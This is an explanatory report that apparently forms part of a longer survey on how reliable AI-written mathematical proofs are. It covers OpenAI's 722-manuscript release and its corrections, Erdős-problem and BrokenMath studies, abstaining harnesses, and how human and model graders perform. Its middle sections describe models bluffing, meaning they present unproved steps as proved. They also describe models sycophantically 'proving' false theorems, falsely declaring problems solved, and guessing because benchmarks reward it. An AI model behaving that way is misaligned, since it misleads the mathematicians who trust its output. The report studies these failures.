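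OpenAI disclosed the 4,000, but it had been less open about an earlier release. In August it released proofs for ten open problems, which its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes as of substantial interest to their fields. Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that there was no news of how many problems the company had tried without solving. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of published claims about open problems, treats its list as evidence about the kinds of claims that appear, not as a count of problems solved.

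After publication, readers find errors only in the papers they read closely. If people have read a fraction r of the manuscripts closely, and those are typical of the rest, the true share of defective manuscripts is about 2.4% ÷ r. If they had read a tenth of the release, that would be 24%. One day is not long enough to read much of it. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a survey of 38 of the families, reports that some manuscripts run to 170–200 pages.

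### The 17 corrections

The corrections vary widely in seriousness. Retraction Watch, in a digest headed *‘Give this paper a good review’*, reports that the sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two dependent manuscripts used. For the other 14, OpenAI listed "proof repairs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and dependencies", along with one correction to an obsolete citation. Fixing a citation does not affect a proof, and clarifying a hypothesis may not either. But the news site Infobae cites an article in The Conversation saying that some of the corrected papers had faults that invalidated their conclusions. So among the known cases, between three and about 16 manuscripts had an invalid proof, or 0.4% to 2.2% of the release.

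Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it discovered the problems in an internal audit. The figure of 17 might be close to the full number of serious defects if the audit covered every manuscript carefully, but it is weak evidence of the total if a few specialists happened to notice something in the papers they opened. OpenAI's reported statements do not give the number of manuscripts it audited.

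OpenAI promised to keep correcting the repository, but the totals reported in the press did not change over the following weeks. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026), which covers events up to 20 November, still gives three withdrawals and 14 revisions. The unchanged totals are mildly reassuring about the most famous claims, which presumably attracted the most readers, but they provide little evidence about the others.

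Liu also reports a result that is hard to reconcile with an error rate of 2.4%. OSVerify, which Liu describes as one of his group's own checking systems, uses one AI agent to propose errors and another to validate them. It found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it was run on, which OpenAI's internal model had overlooked. The 11 proofs are not necessarily invalid, since a mistake can be a slip that takes a minute to fix. Liu also lists the case among selected results, so the 11 may not be typical. But if only one manuscript in 40 contained a mistake, it would be practically impossible for all 11 in a random selection to contain one. Small mistakes are probably far more common than the official corrections suggest.

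### How much of the release a computer has checked

Infobae, citing the repository, reports that about 42% of the main results come with a formalization, a version of the proof that Lean can check. According to Fakti, an OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch that the company had published about 50% of the results without full verification. Liu also writes that about half were unverified at release.

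These figures are compatible. The difference of 8 percentage points could be results that have no formalization but passed some other check that OpenAI considers full verification. The two shares may also have different denominators, since "results" could mean the main theorems, the 372 families or everything the manuscripts claim. OpenAI has been adding formalizations since the release, so the formalized share also depends on the date of the count.

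The definition of "formalized" probably matters more than any of these. Xie labelled 19 of the 38 families as having a formalization of their headline result, and five more as having one only for a companion result. The share is 50%, or 63% if companion results count. One of the 19 families concerns the Mahler conjectures, which are about the volumes of convex shapes. Its manuscripts claim both the symmetric and the general case, but the Lean proof covers only the symmetric one. Xie chose famous problems, so these percentages don't describe the whole release. He did not run any of the Lean code, and the repository's formalization catalogue marks its review status as "unchecked".

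A cautious assumption is that more than half of the main results have no computer-checked proof. An average error rate for the whole release therefore combines results with and without such proofs, two groups that should have quite different error rates. If the 42% figure also applies to manuscripts, and all 17 corrected manuscripts came from the group without computer-checked proofs, about 4% of that group was corrected.

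### What the first readers found

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to turn out correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is concerned about the proofs that Lean has not checked. Alex Townsend of Cornell told Retraction Watch that he suspects people will find more errors. A later Infobae article quotes him as saying that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

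These are informed guesses, because few people have read much of the release. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his specialty, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal verification. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts overwhelming. OpenAI's guide to the material is about 40 pages long.

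Poor writing makes the proofs harder to check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI junk and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favorite problems. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile had a better impression of the papers he looked at, which he thought cited other authors better. A paper that specialists give up on will never appear in a list of corrections, so the least readable manuscripts may look the most reliable when they should count as unverified.

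Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. The list would show how often the model succeeds, and the failed attempts could show how often it presents a wrong proof as complete. Two research groups had already published roughly similar figures for other systems.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its Aletheia system on all 700 that the site then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe what happened to them. Aletheia's own verifier, which is also a language model, judged 212 of the responses potentially correct. Human mathematicians then graded these, and they could definitely mark 200 as right or wrong:

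| Verdict | Responses | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct as intended (included in the 63) | 13 | 6.5% |

The error rate was 68.5%, even after an AI verifier had removed the worst attempts. The other 12 responses were ambiguous, for instance because the problem was open-ended. The rate would be 65% if all of them were counted as valid and 70% if all were counted as invalid. Nobody systematically graded the 488 responses that the verifier had rejected. If all of those were wrong, 91% of the 700 attempts failed.

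Most of the first readers were not experts in the relevant field, and the team chose speed over precision, so some of the 137 may be valid proofs that the readers misjudged. Even careful experts disagreed at times. In the original solution to Problem 1051, an important deduction rested on the phrase "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences imply". Four of five mathematicians accepted it, and the fifth thought it too loose. They still disagreed after a debate, so the team published a solution from another run.

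Of the 63 valid proofs, 50 proved the wrong statement because Aletheia had interpreted the problem in a way Erdős did not intend, which often made it trivial. This was not always the model's fault. The team hadn't given it the website's conventions, so it confused different legitimate meanings of technical terms, and a few problems had errors in the website's text or in Erdős's own writing. The success rate is 31.5% if any valid proof counts, and 6.5% if only the 13 that addressed the intended problem do.

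Nine of the 13 already had solutions in the literature. The team had earlier counted nine apparently novel solutions, but further searches reduced that number to four. Its experts thought none of the four would make a research paper on its own.

If DeepMind had released only these 13 solutions, outside readers would have found hardly any invalid proofs and might have concluded that Aletheia was almost perfectly reliable. The error rate for the same run can appear to be nearly zero or 68.5%, depending on which proofs readers see. Feng and colleagues similarly complain that people who claim AI is accelerating science tend to present the successes and leave out the time spent checking wrong or unoriginal output.

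The 68.5% figure describes a system from December 2025 and should not be applied to OpenAI's manuscripts. OpenAI's model is probably much stronger, and OpenAI had Lean proofs for a large part of its release.

### Problems taken from recent papers

*Bolzano* (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment with a harness of the same name. A separate group of AI agents extracted about 3,800 open problems from research papers, mostly in combinatorics and theoretical computer science. Bolzano flagged possible solutions, and after further screening the team estimates that it solved 214 of the problems, or 44% of the 485 outputs selected for human assessment and 6% of all the problems.

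The estimate is loose. It relies partly on language models' judgments, though feedback from many of the source papers' authors suggests that it is reasonable. The standard for counting a result also differed between collections. For papers from STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, the team counted only four of 41 promising outputs, those that it had checked carefully and the original authors had confirmed. For papers from earlier conferences, it estimated the count at 40 of 57. The resulting rates, about 10% and 70%, are therefore not evidence that the STOC proofs were worse. For two of the four confirmed results, the original authors had reviewed only the main idea.

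*Bolzano* and the Erdős study both used problems that someone had picked out as open questions. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* comes closer to a random sample of current mathematics. It started with 3,030 conjectures that a model had labelled as open in recent preprints, and further filtering left 1,924. It then chose 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each, so that a paper with many conjectures would not dominate the sample.

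GPT-5.6 Sol attempted all 200 conjectures in the first pass, the more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol Pro tried those that remained in the second, and GPT-6 Astra Pro took the last group in the third. The instructions for the first pass were to give a proof, a counterexample or an admission that the conjecture was unresolved, and they included a warning that a flawed proof was far worse than an honest failure. The models claimed to have settled 125 conjectures, 55 with proofs and 70 with counterexamples.

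A new instance of the same model then reviewed each claim, and 84% passed. The researchers looked over the reviews for obvious mistakes but did not have experts check the mathematics. The study therefore does not establish what share of the proofs are valid, and the researchers warn against treating 84% as that share.

A short calculation shows how little the pass rate settles. Suppose the reviewer approves every valid proof, along with a share b of the invalid ones. If v is the true share of valid proofs, then

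0.84 = v + (1 − v) × b, so v = (0.84 − b) ÷ (1 − b)

A perfect reviewer approves no invalid claims, so b is 0 and 84% of all the claims are valid. If the reviewer approves half of the invalid claims, 68% of all the claims are valid, and if it approves 70% of the invalid ones, only 47% are. The model may well repeat its mistakes when it reviews its own work, so b could be high. The reviewer approved all 17 claims from the third pass, which could mean that Astra Pro's arguments were better or that it failed to detect its own errors. In the Erdős study, people accepted less than a third of the responses that Aletheia's verifier had approved, although models have improved since then.

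Some of the counterexamples also seem to miss the point of the conjecture. One was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with a single vertex, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample". Authors often exclude such cases without saying so. A model reviewer judged that a significant portion of the counterexamples from the first two passes relied on this kind of imprecision. These models were newer than Aletheia, so stronger models still seem to misread problems.

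The four collections compare as follows:

| Collection | Problems posed | Solutions put forward | Accepted | Main basis for acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | 722 manuscripts in 372 families | unknown | Lean for about 42% of main results |
| Feng and colleagues | 700 | 212 | 63 | human graders |
| Zámečník and colleagues | about 3,800 | 485 | about 214 | models, with some human checks |
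| *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* | 200 | 125 | 105 | the same model |

Only the second row supports an error rate that rests on human grading of nearly all the solutions put forward.

### How one error spreads

When one manuscript uses a result from another, it inherits any error in that result. The sign error invalidated the proofs in three OpenAI papers this way. Their theorems may still be true, but they remain unproved until someone repairs or replaces the faulty construction.

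A paper that relies on other unverified papers is more likely to be unsound because it can inherit their errors. Suppose that each manuscript independently has a 5% chance of introducing a serious error. If a manuscript relies on three others, the chance that at least one of the four introduces such an error is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Xie warns that some of the 38 families depend on other unverified OpenAI manuscripts. A sound Lean proof of a shared result would keep errors in that result out of later papers, provided that those papers use exactly the statement that Lean checked.

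Errors can also spread beyond the release. One manuscript contains a lemma on the number of gates that certain logic circuits need, and Xie has already used it to extend the manuscript's theorem from circuits of depth three to circuits of every fixed depth. If the lemma is false, Xie's argument fails. Errors can spread within a single system too. Bolzano's agents share written notes from one round to the next, and Zámečník and colleagues point out that once the verifier accepts a false lemma, later agents may repeat it with growing confidence.

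A model building on an earlier proof attempt sometimes catches an error in it. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, seven of the 11 proofs from the third pass built on earlier failed attempts. The model was instructed to treat those attempts as untrusted notes, and in one case it reported that a central inequality in the second attempt was false. Human mathematicians also check the results they borrow, but they can normally rely on published, refereed papers. Most of OpenAI's manuscripts had not been refereed and became available at the same time.

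### What a random audit would need

The simplest way to estimate the error rate of OpenAI's release would be to have specialists read a random sample of the manuscripts in full. None of the existing readings used a random sample. Xie chose manuscripts on famous problems, and Buzzard chose manuscripts in his own field.

The audit should sample families of related papers rather than individual papers, because related papers can share an error. If reviewers had drawn all three withdrawn papers, they would have found one error rather than three independent ones. For each family, they would need to check the main result and every unverified manuscript it relies on. They should report inherited errors separately, because these matter as much as any others to a reader deciding whether to trust a theorem, but the model made the original mistake only once.

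The sample would have to be fairly large. If reviewers found serious errors in 10 of 50 families, the 95% interval would run from 11% to 33%. If they found errors in 30 of 150, it would run from 14% to 27%, or be slightly narrower because 150 is a large share of the 372 families. If they read 50 families and found no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. It would make sense to sample the formalized and unformalized results separately and spend most of the reading time on the unformalized ones. For formalized results, reviewers would mainly compare the Lean statement with the claim in prose.

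Reviewers would also have to work from a fixed copy of the repository, preferably the original release, because OpenAI keeps correcting the files. They would need to decide in advance what counts as a minor repair, and report misread problems, unclear cases and papers they could not follow separately. Otherwise one team could count an unreadable proof as invalid while another left it out of the sample.

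Such an audit would take a lot of expert time. First Proof needed about 30 referees for 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each, and some of OpenAI's manuscripts are more than ten times as long. Checking even 50 families could take a large group of specialists months. But without an audit, mathematicians have to judge each unformalized manuscript individually, and the 2.4% figure is almost no help in doing so.

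The audit would measure the error rate only among the proofs that OpenAI chose to publish. Measuring the rate among all the proofs its model writes would also require OpenAI to release the discarded attempts, or at least a random sample of them. A study can avoid some of this selection bias by choosing its problems in advance. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) did this with 68 open Erdős problems, giving AI systems a budget of $300 for each and having every solution formally verified. This yields a fair success rate but no error rate for prose proofs, because an invalid argument leaves the problem unsolved.

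## Confident bluffing and the option of giving no answer

A system that cannot prove a theorem can return "no solution found", which does not count as an error and takes almost none of a reader's time, whereas a false proof can take days. The Sociable reported that the public models in First Proof's February round instead wrote proofs for all ten problems, and only two were correct.

### What counts as a bluff

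Bluffing means presenting an argument as a complete proof without having established its decisive step. The word comes from exams, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who hand in plausible answers they have little confidence in. A student's lack of confidence is what separates a bluff from a mistake, but readers of a model's proof usually see only the finished text, so it is more practical to check how the text supports the decisive step.

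In an honest mistake, the model gives a reason for a step, but the reason is wrong. DeepSeek-R1 added eight fourth powers incorrectly at the 2025 USAMO, but it stated the total, so anyone could check it. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* describes a subtler case. One version of the system argued that the Euler characteristic, a number assigned to a shape, must be even if the shape has a particular kind of symmetry. It relied on a multiplication rule that holds only under finiteness conditions, which it had not verified. Experts called the proof critically flawed, but it gave a reason for the step.

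A bluff is a label given in place of a reason. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee found one in a proof by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The question was, in effect, whether a suitable choice of inputs can always cancel the infinities in a certain expression. The model cited a "fundamental result" about where the infinities occur, then assumed that no choice of inputs cancels them, which is the wrong answer to the question it was supposed to settle.

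A bluff is deceptive only if the writer believes the step is unproved and intends the reader to think it is proved. Readers can rarely tell this from the text of a proof. Agreeing with a false premise is a different problem, because the error starts with the user, who asks for a proof of something untrue.

Some proofs are hard to classify:

- **A true but unproved step called "standard".** This is harmless if any competent reader could supply the proof. One of the Flash proofs called an elementary fact "well-known", and it was. It is a bluff if the step contains the main difficulty. Aletheia's solution to Problem 8 in February falls in between. None of the seven experts who read it found an error, but two thought that one step, which extends a smoothing from the corners of a surface to its edges, needed more detail. Since the solution did sketch an argument, "gap" seems a fairer word than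 "bluff".
- **A proof that the model doubted only in its preliminary reasoning.** Suppose the reasoning contains "I cannot justify this inequality" and the final text calls the inequality clear. That is a bluff, and it is also some evidence of deception. But doubt alone does not make a bluff. If the text goes on to prove the doubtful step, the proof is sound and the model was merely underconfident.
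- **A valid proof of a weaker statement.** This is a bluff only if the text claims the full result. *Discover and Prove* (2026), which describes an open-source system for theorem proving in Lean, prints a prompt that deals with this directly. It tells the model not to guess or hide gaps, and to begin with a verdict on whether its solution is complete or partial.

### When it pays to submit

Suppose that a valid proof scores 1, no answer scores 0 and an invalid proof scores −c. If a system's proof has probability p of being valid, submitting it earns on average

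p − (1 − p)c

Suppose a correct proof scores 1, a wrong proof scores −c, and giving no answer scores 0. If a proof has probability p of being correct, its expected score is p − c(1 − p), which is more than zero exactly when p > c/(1 + c). With no penalty, a system should submit any proof that has a chance of being correct. With c = 1, it should submit only when that chance is above one half.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for mistakes. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for 90%. For 75%, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

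The right penalty depends on how much harm an error does. If a valid proof saves a mathematician ten days and an invalid one wastes two, then c = 0.2, and she should want to see any proof with more than a one-in-six chance of being right. If she would build a paper on the result without checking it, an error does much more harm and the threshold should be far higher.

The rule is useful only to a system that can tell its good proofs from its bad ones. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to prove 398 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. In its comparison of models, the best configuration, with five runs per theorem, produced a proof that a panel of model graders accepted for 23.6% of the theorems. If c = 1 and a system knows only this average, it should decline every problem and score zero. To do better, it has to recognize the problems on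 which it succeeds, which are roughly a quarter of the total.

For example, a system might attempt 100 theorems and prove half of them. Each valid proof it submits adds a point, and each invalid one subtracts a point. If it rates every proof at 50%, its ratings are accurate on average but don't help it choose which proofs to submit, and submitting them all scores 50 − 50 = 0. If it can instead sort its proofs into 50 with a 90% chance of being valid and 50 with a 10% chance, submitting only the first group gives an expected 45 valid proofs and 5 invalid ones, for a score of 40. The error rate among submitted proofs falls from 50% to 10%, although the proofs themselves are no better.

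Olympiad marking does not penalize bluffing. A blank page and a worthless proof both score zero, and a partial solution earns the same points whether or not it claims to be complete. A false claim of completeness can therefore raise a model's score, if the grader misses the gap, but cannot lower it. Because olympiad results usually list only points, readers can learn very little from them about how often models admit failure.

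### Why models might learn to guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace confident falsehoods to both main stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Their main theorem relates the errors a model produces to the errors it would make in recognizing valid statements. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can serve as a classifier, by counting a statement as valid when its probability is above a cutoff. If this classifier gets a share m of a balanced test wrong, the model's own error rate is at least

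2m − V/E − δ

where V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are off at the cutoff. Both are typically small, so the error rate is at least about 2m.

The bound is most useful for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Theorem numbers and paper titles are facts of this kind, so the argument may help explain invented citations. It explains faulty logic less well, because a model can learn the rules that determine whether a deduction is valid. In the paper's example of such learning, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and counted one.

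The second stage, post-training, is supposed to remove confident falsehoods. But Kalai and colleagues point out that developers judge their models by benchmarks that mostly set c = 0. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Two of the nine, MATH and Omni-MATH, are mathematical. On such benchmarks, a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks to adopt stated penalties for wrong answers, as some human exams have done. They argue that a separate hallucination test would have little influence alongside the main benchmarks.

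This account of the incentive is convincing, but it's less clear how much of the behavior it explains. The paper argues from incentives and does not test whether a model trained under penalties bluffs less. Developers also use rewards other than benchmark scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, that reward models trained on their ratings learn the same preference, and that using a language model as the judge makes the problem worse. If so, a penalty on benchmarks would leave part of the cause in place.

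As Kalai and colleagues observe, a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which proposes a questionnaire for rating models' reliability, cites a proof that no language model can match a computable "ground truth" on every input. This could be taken to mean that no training can remove the errors, but the proof counts any departure from the right answer as a hallucination, presumably including a refusal to answer. It limits how many questions a model can answer correctly, but the model can still decline to answer the rest instead of bluffing.

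The three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" are also too crude for proofs, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that such categories are crude in general. A proof that omits a case would receive the same penalty, c, as one that relies on an invented theorem. A correct lemma with an honest account of what is missing would score zero, though a mathematician might find it more useful than no answer.

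### Proofs of false theorems

A false theorem has no valid proof, so a model can avoid error only by refusing to prove it as stated. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested ten models on such theorems. The same three researchers had also worked on the 2025 USAMO test.

They took more than 600 problems from 2025 contests and had GPT-5 mini use the official or a verified solution to turn each one into a false but plausible statement. An IMO medalist then refined the wording and removed alterations that were meaningless or too easy to spot. This left 504 problems, of which 321 were originally proof problems and 183 had asked for a final answer. For example, a USAMO problem that asked for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root was changed to ask for a proof that it has none. Other altered problems ask for a proof of a wrong numerical answer or for an example of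 something that does not exist.

The model could disprove the statement and recover the original theorem, notice only that the statement was false, prove the original theorem without mentioning the change, or "prove" the false statement, which Petrov and colleagues call sycophantic. GPT-5 mini classified each response by majority vote over three calls, and its labels matched human labels in 95% of 250 test cases.

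The table gives the share of sycophantic responses for six of the models. The last two columns divide the proof problems by whether the model proved the original, true version, according to a small grader model.

| Model | All problems | Proof problems | Original solved | Original unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0% | 38.9% | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.7% | 43.0% | 42.4% | 43.2% |
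| Grok-4 | 43.4% | 44.6% | 41.0% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 46.6% | 57.6% | 37.1% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.1% | 78.8% | 55.6% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.2% | 67.3% | 57.3% | 70.9% |

Most models bluffed more on problems they could not solve, which is consistent with guessing when stuck. But GPT-5 also "proved" the false version of about one in five theorems whose true version it could prove. It was capable of detecting the error in those cases, so the request for a proof probably influenced its answer. Models that solved a larger share of the original problems were generally less sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.62 between that share and the sycophancy rate. DeepSeek-V3.1 was an exception, with the third-highest share solved and the highest sycophancy rate.

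Several remedies helped, though none solved the problem. Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement before trying to prove it cut its rate by 34 points, to about 36%. The improvement came mostly from responses that proved the original theorem without saying so. Those proofs may be valid, but a careless user could still believe the false statement. Having the small model Qwen3-4B check and revise its own work lowered its rate from 55.6% to 43.1%, while training it on 13,000 examples of good behavior lowered the rate only to 51.0%. Rates rose by up to 15.6 points when the researchers edited a conversation so that the false theorem seemed to come from the model, which is a concern for systems that propose conjectures and then try to prove them.

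These rates describe 2025 models under a particular kind of pressure, and they should not be applied to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Yang and colleagues adapted BrokenMath prompts, including checks for false premises, for 2026 models. But their problems are theorems from published papers, so their acceptance rates do not show how often the newer models would accept a false theorem. Newer models still make confident false claims. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of systems in which several models search for proofs together, reproduces a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly declared a problem solved with the value 3/5 and wrongly added that a known limit of 2/3 was not tight.

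### Systems that decline

Google built Aletheia to withhold doubtful proofs. Its developers regard unreliability as the main obstacle to using AI in research mathematics, and they suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer solutions in exchange for greater accuracy. They ran two versions on First Proof's February problems. Both versions failed to give a solution to the same four problems, either printing "No solution found" or running out of time.

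InfoQ (2026) was too generous in contrasting this with "hallucinating a convincing but flawed answer". One version wrote a proof for one of the four problems, and a separate checking step discarded it as wrong. Nor does running out of time involve judging a proof. Both versions also submitted bad proofs. Of the six solutions from each, experts rejected two from one version and one, based on a misreading of the question, from the other. The six-out-of-six record comes from choosing the better solution to each problem afterwards.

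The harness, rather than the model that writes the proofs, can decide whether to decline to answer. *Theoria* (2026) describes a harness that explicitly separates these roles. One component proposes a solution in prose, another rewrites it as a series of steps with every premise stated, and several judges audit the steps. If an audit fails, a filter removes pedantic objections, and the system attempts a limited number of repairs before it declines.

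The limit on repairs matters because each new attempt gives the checker another chance to approve an invalid proof. If a checker wrongly approves 5% of invalid proofs and its checks are independent, the chance that it approves at least one of 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. On one February problem, Aletheia used about ten times as much computing as its developers had seen before, partly because its proofs needed more rounds before the verifier accepted them. One version produced a correct proof, and the other produced the flawed argument about Euler characteristics. The final checking step had judged that argument fixable and revised it without removing the flaw.

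A refusal can also be an accident. In the run from *Viva La Vida*, three models were assigned to review the false claim about 3/5. Two rejected it on mathematical grounds, but the third never delivered a review because of a software error, which the system recorded as a rejection. That default is safe, but anyone counting the system's refusals would wrongly treat the error as a sign of good judgment.

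### Siege's five abstentions

Siege, Anthropic's harness, was the only system to leave problems unanswered when First Proof introduced negative scores in October 2026. It gave no answer for Problems 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10, and got three of the other five right.

If every correct proof counts as 1 and every incorrect one as −1, which simplifies the actual scores, Siege earned 3 − 2 = 1 point. If it had also submitted proofs for the other five problems and got k of them right, it would have gained k points and lost 5 − k, so abstaining was the better choice unless at least three of those proofs would have been correct. Nobody knows how many would have been correct, because the withheld proofs were never graded.

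A little indirect evidence suggests that Siege declined hard problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that another harness, Ansatz, failed to solve two of the ten problems, Problems 4 and 9, within its time limit. Siege had declined both. However, if Siege had chosen the five problems it declined at random, they would have included both of these 22% of the time. Other systems solved every problem that Siege declined, so AI could solve all of them in October.

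Even if all five withheld proofs would have failed, which is the assumption most favorable to Siege, the results would not prove that it could identify which proofs to withhold. Siege would then have had three valid proofs out of ten and submitted all three, but a system choosing five proofs at random would do the same one time in 12. A convincing test would need many more problems, and graders would also have to see the withheld drafts.

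The abstentions show that a system can leave half of a hard test blank when the rules reward it for doing so. But two of the five proofs Siege did submit were wrong, so abstaining on some problems doesn't guarantee that the submitted proofs are correct. GPT-6 Astra submitted everything and would have outscored Siege at this penalty, earning 7 − 3 = 4 points on the simplified scale. Siege's record would beat Astra's only if the penalty c were above 4, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%.

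Negative scoring did not stop the others from submitting bad proofs. Humanize submitted ten flawed proofs and would have scored higher by leaving those answers blank. A penalty can change a system's behavior only if the system takes the penalty into account and has some way to detect its own failures.

### Whether stated confidence tracks validity

A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the proofs to which it assigns 80% confidence are valid. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, while *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes models as systematically overconfident. Both can be true, since a model may judge a short answer well and still miss a bad step in a long argument.

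There is little evidence on whether a model's stated confidence tracks the validity of its proofs. Petrov and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each altered problem from two Qwen models, asked for a numerical confidence with each response, and then kept either the most or the least confident one. Keeping the most confident response should have reduced the number of false proofs if confidence tracked validity, but it made no useful difference. The only noticeable improvement, 6.4 points for Qwen3-235B, came from keeping the least confident response, perhaps because the model reports lower confidence when it has detected a problem with the question. Both models are old and all the statements were false, so the result may not apply to newer models or ordinary problems. Still, it suggests that a model's stated confidence in a proof deserves little trust until someone has tested how well it tracks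 validity.

First Proof's June round offers a cruder measure. All five solutions that included an admission of incompleteness failed, as did half of those without one, so the absence of an admission did not reliably indicate a correct proof.

Kalai and colleagues propose a test that does not require a model to state its confidence as a number. A tester gives the model the same problems under several stated penalties for invalid proofs and checks whether it submits fewer proofs, with a lower error rate, as the penalty rises. At a penalty of 9, a model that follows the rule should submit only proofs with more than a 90% chance of being valid, so fewer than 10% of its submissions should fail on average. First Proof has used only one scoring scale with negative marks so far, so its results cannot show whether any system adjusts its submissions to the penalty.

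## How reliably people and models detect flawed proofs

A model's stated confidence is weak evidence of whether its proof is valid, so readers rely on graders, who also make mistakes. Approving an invalid proof, called a false acceptance, makes the model's error rate look lower than it is, and rejecting a valid proof makes it look higher.

### How often human graders agree

The largest test of human graders comes from *The Open Proof Corpus*, in which 13 judges marked 5,062 proofs as valid or invalid. The judges had all competed at the IMO or reached the last stage of selection for it. About a tenth of the proofs were marked separately by two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them.

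If each judge is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This gives p ≈ 5%, which the researchers take as the error rate of a single judge. The formula assumes that judges are as likely to reject a valid proof as to accept an invalid one, but the coordinator who reviewed the disagreements found that most arose because a judge had overlooked an error. If judges instead never reject a valid proof and miss a share m of the invalid ones, the 43% acceptance rate and the 9.6% disagreement rate imply that m is about 8% and that 62% of the proofs are invalid, compared with the 57% that the judges rejected.

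Even 8% may be optimistic, because the agreement rate also counts cases where both judges miss a well-hidden flaw.

People agree less often on partial credit. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems and had two annotators score the 48 resulting proofs from 0 to 7 with a marking scheme. The annotators gave the same score to 58% of the proofs and came within one point of each other on 85%, but a one-point difference can still decide whether a proof counts as valid.

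There are fewer figures on how reliably referees judge research proofs. First Proof's June referees apparently agreed on which solutions should pass, but the mathematicians in the Erdős study continued to disagree about one proof.

### Reading time, overlooked errors and disputes

Contest proofs can be quick to grade. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, had four undergraduates label 864 proofs, 48 for each of 18 contest problems. Two of them read every proof, and a third settled disagreements. The work took about 90 hours, or roughly three minutes per reading. They could work this fast partly because a grader who has understood a problem can apply that understanding to all 48 attempts, an advantage that a referee of a research proof doesn't have.

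The judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* each read about 15 proofs a day on average for four weeks. Models reported failing to solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 invalid solutions, and all but five of those 114 came from o3. Yang and colleagues found that some flaws are harder to notice than others. When they removed key steps from a correct human proof and had a model fill them in, the errors were subtle omissions and unjustified transitions in an otherwise competent text.

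The corpus team gave its judges a list of possible problems in each proof, written by o4-mini, without a verdict. The judges reported that they worked faster and caught more errors. To check whether they had also begun to copy the model's opinions, the team compared how often judges agreed with o4-mini before and after the change, and found no significant difference. This is reassuring about bias but a little puzzling, because agreement should have risen slightly if the lists helped judges find real errors that o4-mini had noticed.

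The projects settled disagreements between readers differently. The undergraduates used a third reader, First Proof's editors chose one verdict after hearing from the referees, and the corpus's coordinator examined the reasons for each disagreement. Judges for the corpus could also decline to grade a proof or mark a verdict as uncertain, which they did for under 3% of proofs. Voting is the weakest of these methods, because one correct objection is enough to show that a proof is invalid, however many readers missed the flaw. It is safer to have the dissenting reader show the others the faulty step.

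### How a model grader works

A model grader is a language model that receives a problem, a proof and marking instructions, then writes an assessment ending in a score or verdict. Its designers can also give it a reference solution or a marking scheme, and run it several times and combine the results.

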